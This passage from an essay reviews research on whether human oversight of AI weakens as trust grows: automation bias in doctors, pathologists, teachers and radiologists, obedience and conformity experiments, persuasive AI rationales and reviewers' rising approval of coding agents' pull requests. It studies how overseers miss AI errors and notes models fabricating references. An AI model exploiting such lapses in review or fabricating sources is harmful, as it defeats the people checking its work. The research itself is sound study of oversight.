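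Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. On this view, a person who follows bad advice has often paid too little attention to the evidence against it, even if that evidence is on the screen in front of her, so an apparent mistake in weighing evidence may have begun as a lapse in monitoring.

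Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that both problems affect experts as well as novices. They hold that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. An employer therefore can't assume that a senior developer is immune, or that a second reviewer will notice what the first one missed.

### Experts who received wrong advice from AI

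Recent experiments with AI advice have mostly tested for commission errors. Researchers knowingly give professionals a wrong recommendation and see how many follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were unaltered for 22 doctors and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT.

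Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which doctors had received the errors. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent for doctors with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the unadjusted difference on the other three must have been about 23 points.

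This is a large effect, but it may overstate the harm done by wrong advice. No group worked without AI, and correct advice presumably helped the doctors who received it, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

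The Pakistani trial did not measure trust as an outcome. Its registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, infers automation bias from the difference in scores. But a doctor might have accepted a wrong diagnosis because she trusted ChatGPT, or because she had 12.5 minutes per case and the diagnosis sounded plausible.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system and the errors it actually made. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and then to estimate the same images again at least two weeks later with the AI's prediction in view. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

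The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the threshold for one method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the system. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and the other 38, about 7 per cent of all the assisted estimates, made a correct estimate wrong.

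Even so, the AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An average can improve while some individual decisions get worse, and a patient whose sample falls on the wrong side of the threshold may get a misleading test result. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, since estimates of this kind vary a good deal and the experts never repeated the task without it.

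There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common. But the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it, and the experts generally moved further towards the AI's figures. Rosbach and colleagues measured this reliance and asked the experts how confident they were in their own estimates, but did not measure trust in the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, perhaps because agreement with the AI had reassured them.

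### When only the label changes

Both medical studies leave open whether people defer to AI specifically or to any advice that sounds competent. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) addressed this by showing each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with the same wrong mark, 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the mark at random to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system, and asked each teacher what mark the work deserved.

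A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. A teacher who left the mark at 5 was therefore three points too harsh in the first case or three points too lenient in the second.

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points off on average if they believed a colleague had given it and 1.59 if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the 1.39-point error. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

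The effect on marks was less alarming than the 22 per cent figure suggests. Teachers still removed almost half of the three-point error when the mark was labelled as an AI's. They corrected lenient marks less well, ending up 1.93 points off when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as an AI's. Reluctance to lower a pupil's mark seems to have mattered more than any special deference to machines.

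Even a small effect is informative because the task was easy. Anyone who read the list could work out the right mark, so the teachers who left the AI's harsh mark in place knew enough to correct it. The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some groups' uncertainty ranges overlap.

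Unlike the medical researchers, Goulas and colleagues asked about beliefs close to trust, having the teachers rate the source of the mark after grading on qualities such as ability and good intent. They calculate that perceived ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the label's effect on harsh marks. Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence."

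There are two reasons to doubt that the AI label increased deference by making the grader seem more able. Teachers rated the grader's ability after settling on a mark, so those who had left the grader's mark unchanged may have given high ratings to justify their decision. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague on average, even when the mark was harsh, although the difference was smaller then.

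### Better screening with some wrong deference

Mammography provides a laboratory example of automation bias and good evidence that AI can improve results in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

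| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The ten correct suggestions at the start imitate how a familiar system earns trust. But every radiologist saw them, so the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred less without them.

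Whether such a reader is better off with AI depends on how often the AI errs. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70 per cent of mammograms correctly on her own, and that the percentages in the table hold at any AI error rate. If the AI is wrong 30 per cent of the time, as in the experiment, she gets 0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8, or about 62 per cent right, and would do better without it. If it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, she gets about 77 per cent right, seven points more than on her own, although she still misjudges four in five of the mammograms the AI gets wrong.

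A large Swedish trial found an improvement of this kind in real screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, reported on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI support found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although that difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI had also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

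Screening with AI would find 805 of every 1,000 cancers and miss 195, while screening without it would find 738. A radiologist might have noticed some of the 195 if the AI had not rated the images as low-risk. The detection rates don't separate these from cancers that nobody could have seen. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall even if radiologists miss some because they defer to the AI.

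The trial bears mainly on the erosion argument's fourth premise, that the harm from missed faults outweighs the benefit of the saved attention. A hospital that compares total results may reasonably accept some wrong deference in exchange for more detected cancers and less reading. Those results don't show that its radiologists are good at catching the AI's mistakes, a skill that would matter a great deal if an update made the system worse.

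Doctors in ordinary practice may also defer less than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted medical consultations. To check whether doctors were copying PreA's assessments, the researchers compared notes written with and without its help. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors defer in the rare case when the chatbot is wrong, because a few bad decisions would barely alter the overall pattern.

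### How much of this is trust?

People who trust AI more seem to accept more of its bad advice. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Those who accepted more of that advice were also more likely to trust AI in health care. The correlation was 0.35, so trust accounts for about 12 per cent of the variance in acceptance. Even this may not be an effect of trust, since following the advice may have led people to think better of AI.

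Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (*AI & Society*) and argue that excessive trust is not the only cause of automation bias. It interacts with other influences, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how hard an output is to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. A reviewer who would need an hour to test a recommendation may accept it despite serious doubts, as Omar did when he installed the library upgrade.

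Alberdi and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2009. They argue that the term "over-reliance" suggests a misunderstanding of these errors and can lead organisations to the wrong remedy. Training is a popular remedy, but it does not address every cause. For example, two radiologists might miss a tumour that the computer failed to mark. The first might skip the unmarked part of the image. The second might examine it, see a faint shadow, and take the absence of a mark as a reason to think the shadow harmless. Telling them to look at the whole image would help only the first.

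These objections weaken the second premise as a general explanation but don't refute it. Trust can be one cause among several, and it can make the others worse. A developer who doesn't have time to review everything will probably skip reviewing the work of whichever agent or colleague she trusts most.

### Trust that grows over months

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether human oversight erodes as people come to trust an AI. The teachers typically spent about seven minutes on the whole survey and judged a single AI mark, while the doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes. Both groups had hardly any time to learn how good the AI was at the task, so any trust they had in it came from their training, their earlier use of such tools or its general reputation.

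The 1993 simulator study lasted longer, but complacency appeared after about 20 minutes. If most of the decline in monitoring happens that quickly, a reviewer may monitor only slightly worse in her second month than on her first afternoon. Monitoring could also decline quickly within each session and slowly over the months, with the two effects adding up. An experiment that ends after two hours cannot distinguish these possibilities.

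The experiments also contain far more errors than a trusted system would produce. In the Pakistani trial, the doctors who received flawed advice saw planted errors in half of their cases, and in the mammogram experiment 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. People who see errors that often may become suspicious. A developer whose coding agent makes one serious mistake in 500 commands gets no such warning, and she may be less likely than the doctors to catch the mistake.

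Long experience could also make people better reviewers. A developer who has worked with one agent for six months may know that it handles tests well and often gets file permissions wrong. She can concentrate on permissions and catch more faults in less time than a newcomer who reads everything with equal care. The doctors and teachers had no chance to learn a system's weaknesses this way, and they seldom found out the consequences of their mistakes.

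If people report their trust in AI before they review its suggestions, their answers cannot be excuses for what they did in the review. Kern and Kreuter's *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment with 2,784 participants, some of whom completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation a week before they reviewed any AI suggestions. But the second premise is about what happens to one person as her trust changes, and a single survey compares trusting people with sceptical people, who may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about the task.

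To test that, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months, ask about their trust at intervals, and plant errors of similar difficulty throughout. They would also have to record workload, the system's true error rate, and what each reviewer opened before deciding. If a reviewer's trust rose and she caught fewer planted errors while her workload and the error rate stayed the same, the second and third premises would have much stronger support than any one-session experiment can give them.

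## Obeying and conforming to an AI as an authority

A developer who approves a coding agent's command on her first day with a team, despite suspecting it is wrong, may be treating the agent as an authority. She has never worked with the agent before, so trust built over months of good results can't explain her approval. If people readily defer in this way, oversight can fail before trust has had time to grow.

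Suppose the agent asks her to approve a command that rebuilds a database and adds, "This has to run before the tests." She doubts it but approves anyway. There are several possible explanations:

- She obeyed an order. She took the message as an instruction from a source with the standing to give one.
- She conformed to an opinion. Disagreeing felt awkward, or she took the disagreement itself as a sign that she was wrong.
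- She believed an expert. She decided that the agent knows more about databases than she does.

Conformity and belief in an expert overlap, because a stated opinion is also evidence. Experimenters can still distinguish obedience, conformity and belief in an expert by changing one circumstance at a time. Obedience should fall if the person giving the order has no authority, and conformity due to awkwardness should disappear when answers are private. Belief in an expert should persist in both cases, but not once people learn that the expert is often wrong.

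### Milgram's experiments and the overseer's position

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited men around New Haven for what he described as a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to test a "learner" in the next room and punish every wrong answer with an electric shock. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

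In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts. Milgram varied the set-up many times and collected the results in *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Variation | Participants who continued to the maximum |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, experimenter present | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An apparent fellow participant gives the orders | 20% |
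| Two apparent fellow participants refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the shock level himself | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant helps | 92.5% |

Milgram argued that people who accept an authority come to see themselves as instruments of its wishes and stop feeling responsible. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity*, argue instead that participants identified with the experiment's scientific purpose and continued because they thought it worthwhile. They point out that the last of the experimenter's four prods, the only one that is plainly an order, was the least effective. In Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, nobody who heard it went on. Participants heard it only after resisting the other three, so this evidence alone is weak. But when Haslam, Reicher and Birney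 gave different participants different prods in a milder online task in 2014, the order was again the least effective.

Milgram's obedience rates are open to doubt. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry et al., 2020) analysed his follow-up questionnaires and found that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

Milgram's participants took orders from a scientist in his own laboratory, whereas a developer overseeing a coding agent outranks it. When the orders came from someone with no special standing, four in five participants refused to continue to the highest shock. On Milgram's account, a coding agent should therefore have little power to command people unless their employer tells them to follow it. In that case they are obeying the employer, as a nurse obeys her hospital when it tells her to follow the software.

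Haslam and Reicher's account gives more reason for concern because it does not depend on rank, and the developer and the agent are working towards the same goal. Milgram's procedure also resembles agent work in some respects. A long task reaches the developer as a series of small requests for approval, each only slightly different from the last, and the agent carries out the action. Participants were most willing to continue when somebody else pressed the switch. But the developer has more control than they did, since the command can't run unless she approves it.

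### People who follow robots

Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged an emergency for *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room. For half of them, it went into the wrong room on the way. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving by the marked door they had come in through.

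The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. It is just as plausible that participants trusted the robot's expertise, since a machine presented as an emergency guide might well have information about a better exit. In small follow-up tests the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the way they had entered, which is harder to defend as reasonable. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot err, and although all of them followed it, the true rate could be as low as about 75 per cent. Some participants may also have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger.

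Robots are less successful than people in Milgram's role of the insistent experimenter. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., 2013), a person or a small robot told participants to keep renaming computer files, a task that did them no good and was so tedious that most wanted to stop. About 86 per cent of those with the human experimenter continued for the full 80 minutes. Fewer did so with the robot, but 46 per cent still obeyed it to the end. Participants also protested significantly more to the robot, as *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) notes in its review of research on compliance with robots.

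Giving a robot a higher rank does not reliably make people more compliant. In one experiment that McClurg describes, people complied more when they thought the robot had greater authority than the experimenter, and in another they followed whichever teammate had authority, human or robot. But Saunderson and Nejat found that people were more willing to do what a robot asked when it acted as a peer than as an authority, and Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments administered by a robot.

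Height, a physical cue of status, can make people comply less with a robot, although they usually comply more with taller people. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic table into a room where a student was waiting for course credit, carrying a tablet with a request to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The 44 students answered more questions when the robot was 95 centimetres tall than when it was 132 centimetres tall.

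None of these participants had the job of supervising the robot. But if the peer result holds for software, overseers should worry more about an AI that makes suggestions like a helpful colleague, as most coding agents do, than about one that gives orders.

### Agreeing with an AI's opinion

Conformity research usually starts from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of accomplices give the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers matched the group's. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, the wish to be accepted, from informational influence, the assumption that the others know something.

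In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Asch's design to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. They divided 165 participants in Russia into four groups. A control group answered alone. Participants in the second group joined a video call with six accomplices and answered after hearing most of them. The third group heard answers that supposedly came from an AI but were recordings played by an assistant. The fourth heard the same kind of answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the researchers had the accomplices or the supposed AI give answers that went against accepted norms.

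The researchers scored conformity on an index where they treat a lower score as more conformity. The human majority scored 1.12, the AI with reasons 1.23 and the AI without reasons 1.56. Adding reasons therefore lowered the AI's score by 0.33, a statistically significant difference. The researchers call the AI with reasons functionally equivalent to a human majority because its score did not differ significantly from the majority's. But that difference of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.15, so the true difference could be as large as the 0.33 between the two AIs.

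More seriously, the paper defines conformity as agreement with the scripted answers but calculates the index as the distance from "predicted" answers taken from the control group, who heard no script. By that calculation, a low score would mean that a person's answers were close to the control group's. The ranking of the groups is therefore uncertain until the researchers resolve this discrepancy.

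Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them privately on individual forms. Among those who faced a human majority, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent for those who faced an AI that gave reasons and 0.8 per cent for those whose AI gave none. This comparison does not depend on the index. People often hid their views from the group, but they had little reason to hide them from a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

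Social pressure from an AI therefore seems weak, at least when the AI is a recorded voice in a laboratory. People who agree with an AI probably believe its answer. This makes the AI's influence harder to detect, because an overseer who has changed her mind will defend the AI's answer as her own.

A trial with professionals had similar results. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Four analytical decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option to the analysts, who did not know about the coin flip.

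Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Afterwards, more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

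Both options were defensible, so these analysts did not miss an error by agreeing, and a good argument is often a sensible reason to change one's mind. But the coin flip means that another agent would have argued just as honestly for the opposite choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as evidence about human oversight. The trial also bears on the erosion argument's first premise, because if people follow a persuasive agent 86 per cent of the time in a single task, months of growing trust can't raise that figure much.

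AI advice can also sway people who have no view of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions, chosen because the AI got them wrong, and could always decline to answer. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), access to the AI's advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44 per cent to 3 per cent and accuracy from 27 per cent to 9 per cent. Accuracy fell partly because of the choice of questions. The drop in "I don't know" answers matters more for oversight, because a reviewer who doesn't know enough to judge a command needs to notice that and say so. Participants declined more often when they were rewarded for accuracy and penalised for mistakes, but still much less often than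 when they had no AI.

In a 440-person experiment, participants were less confident when AI advice contradicted their judgement, and the drop was larger among those who rejected the advice (Salvador, 2026, *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*). An overseer who rightly overrules a system may still feel less sure of herself afterwards.

### Why written reasons increase agreement

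The AI in the Russian experiment was more influential when it gave reasons. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reports a field experiment with real decisions that shows where reasons have this effect. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They had 228 people, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real submissions to a competition on health equity. Screeners had two and a half minutes to decide whether each submission should go on to the next round.

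Each screener worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Some criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, while others were matters of judgement, such as whether the submission was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners matched GPT-4's recommendation 54 per cent of the time when they could not see it, 73 per cent when they saw only the recommendation, and 75 per cent when they also saw the rationale.

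The small difference between 73 and 75 per cent hides a large one. This breakdown shows how often screeners agreed with each kind of recommendation:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Working alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

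Rationales increased agreement by about 12 percentage points on matters of judgement, but not on passes or factual failures. A screener can check whether a prototype exists, so a paragraph about it does not change her answer. She has no such test for whether a submission is worth a reviewer's time, so a coherent argument can replace her own impression. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

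Agreeing with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had set it to be strict because MIT Solve wanted to eliminate more than half the submissions, and screeners working alone passed 68 per cent. Some of those who moved towards the AI may have been learning the organisation's standard. But that can't explain the additional effect of the rationales, since the recommendations without rationales were equally strict.

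*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later version of the study, reports that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, but that rationales brought no improvement over bare recommendations, despite the additional agreement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version, in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In that version, rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an expert panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

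The working paper also reports how much screeners trusted the AI's recommendations, which they rated after the session. Those who reported more trust were more likely to follow its advice to pass a submission. But when GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on a matter of judgement and gave a rationale, its influence was about the same whatever the screener's trust rating. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a persuasive argument can sway a reviewer who doesn't particularly trust its source.

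In other experiments, too, explanations increased reliance more dependably than they improved decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations made people rely on AI predictions somewhat more, with no substantial change in accuracy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2 per cent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5 per cent when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. However, the differences among the four kinds of support they tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the researchers concluded that no kind works best everywhere. An explanation is more likely to help when the reader can check it, for example when the agent says a folder is empty and the developer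 can open it.

### Fluency and confidence as signs of competence

People have good reason to be impressed by a confident, well-phrased answer from another person. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007), a confident witness was more believable than a hesitant one until an error came to light, and less believable afterwards. A speaker who expects others to find out her mistakes should therefore sound certain only when she has good grounds, which lets her listeners treat her confidence as evidence. Fluency is also evidence, because it usually takes years of study to talk easily about a subject like databases.

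A language model has no reputation to protect, and it can write about an unfamiliar subject as easily and fluently as a familiar one. How confident it sounds depends on its training. If the people who rate its answers prefer a confident tone and can't always spot mistakes, training will reward that tone even when the answer is wrong. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that a model's prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is correct. He cites a check of research proposals drafted by an advanced model without access to the literature, in which 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated.

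An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a human adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and sounds confident in 80 per cent of her right answers but only 20 per cent of her wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 56 are confident and right and 6 are confident and wrong, so a confident answer is right about 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose a model is also right 70 per cent of the time but sounds confident in 95 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. Its confident answers are still right only 70 per cent of the time, so a reviewer can't use its confidence to tell which answers are right. If she trusts its confidence as much as the adviser's, she will expect one in ten of its confident answers to be wrong, when in fact three in ten are. By Lijo's formula, she will then check too little.

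The argument overstates how reliable human confidence is, since many people make confident predictions for years without facing consequences for their mistakes. An AI company can also restore some of the missing penalty by penalizing confident errors more than hesitant ones during training. Users can test whether a particular model's confidence is meaningful by counting how often its confident answers are right.

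### When people reject a machine's advice

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

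Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people identical advice on questions such as how much a person in a photograph weighed, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. National security experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

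These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had not seen the model at work were also fairly willing to use it. Appreciation of the algorithm also weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo et al., 2019) reported that people trust algorithms less on tasks that seem subjective. The Russian participants who heard an AI's moral verdicts without reasons mostly dismissed them, and some called the machine soulless or badly trained. Written reasons appear to overcome some of this resistance, as they did for the screeners on matters of judgement.

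The evacuation experiment showed that seeing a mistake does not always make people wary. Those participants faced smoke and an alarm, and may have thought that a bad guide to a meeting room could still know the emergency exits. A developer at her desk is more like the forecasters. If her agent deletes an important file in its first week, she may distrust it for longer than its record justifies and check its work more than she needs to. This aversion counts against the erosion argument, but only after she notices an error.

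People's aversion to algorithms may be easy to overcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An AI agent that lets a developer edit a command before she approves it may win her acceptance in the same way, even if she only ever changes a file name.

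## How people review AI agents as they gain experience with them

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes or hours. Researchers have begun to analyse records of how people work with coding agents over weeks and months, and to test whether programmers notice planted faults. The results are the most direct evidence on the erosion argument's first three premises: trust grows with use, people check the AI's work less as their trust grows, and they then miss faults.

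Trust is only one possible reason a developer might approve more and read less over time. She may have approval fatigue, where answering many prompts has left her with little attention for the next one. Or she may have become habituated, so that she responds less to the prompts because she has seen so many similar ones. A tired or habituated developer might click through a prompt even from an agent she considers unreliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses "approval fatigue" more broadly, for inattention that could have any of these causes.

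### Reviewers who approve more over time

On GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, people propose changes to a program in pull requests. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only leave comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of pull requests that AI agents submitted over seven months in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests.

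The researchers divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. Approvals rose from 27.9 per cent of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so the study covers people's first weeks of working with agents better than long-term use.

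Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments (remarks on particular lines of code). The average fell by 22 per cent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly changed wrote about as many as before.

Yu and colleagues consider three interpretations:

- Good results may have taught reviewers that the agents' code deserves more approval.
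- A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving.
- Repeated good experiences may have made approval a reflex, so that they inspected less.

The researchers favour habituation, their term for reflexive approval, over learned trust as the explanation, mainly because of the comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. This doesn't follow, because in Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who correctly believes that faults have become rarer should spend less time looking for them. Calibrated trust therefore also predicts less inspection.

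The number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully people review code, because better code gives even the most careful reviewer less to comment on. Comments may also have fallen because reviewers approved more often. The share of reviews that withheld approval fell from 72.1 to 57.6 per cent between the first tenth and the last, a drop of one-fifth. If reviewers comment mainly when they withhold approval, and wrote as much in each of those reviews as before, comments would also drop by about a fifth, which is close to what happened. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that drew on the same collection of pull requests and found that the median pull request had no inline comments, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The average number of comments therefore depends on a minority of heavily discussed changes.

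Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they note that all four main agents were updated during 2025. They fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's record to separate the effect of experience from that of date. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had written but hardly at all with the date. If the code had been steadily improving, approval should have risen with the date too. This is their best evidence that the reviewers changed. But experience and date increase together for every reviewer, and a record of 17 reviews is too short to separate their effects reliably. People who reviewed more than one agent became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 points, which could mean that the reviewers had changed or that all three agents had improved.

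In January 2025, reviewers on the same projects approved agents' code 30.7 per cent of the time and human code 37.8 per cent of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points above that. If reviewers had simply grown tired or lenient, they should have approved more of both.

The remaining explanations are growing trust in agents, better agents, and a change in who does which work. If programmers hand their easy tasks to agents, the pull requests they still write themselves will be harder to approve. The comparison also pools all reviewers by month, because only 26 of them reviewed enough agent-written code in both the early and late months to be tracked individually.

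Reviewers also showed signs of a heavier workload. As they gained experience, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that is presumably waiting time, and it is not known how long reviewers spent reading.

Some of the reduction in checking seems to reflect lower risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some pull requests without any review. In these projects, 69 per cent of agents' pull requests that changed tests went in unreviewed, compared with 41 per cent for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and 25 per cent for bug fixes. For human pull requests, the share was between 8 and 14 per cent for every type. This pattern would be expected if reduced checking is reasonable, since a bug fix changes what the program does for its users and a new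 test usually doesn't. But a faulty test can still do harm by hiding a fault in the code it is supposed to check.

*Habituation at the Gate* is therefore good evidence that people approve a larger share of agents' code as they gain experience reviewing it, but weak evidence that they examine it less than they should. It cannot test the third premise because nobody established which approved changes were faulty.

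### From approving each action to watching the agent

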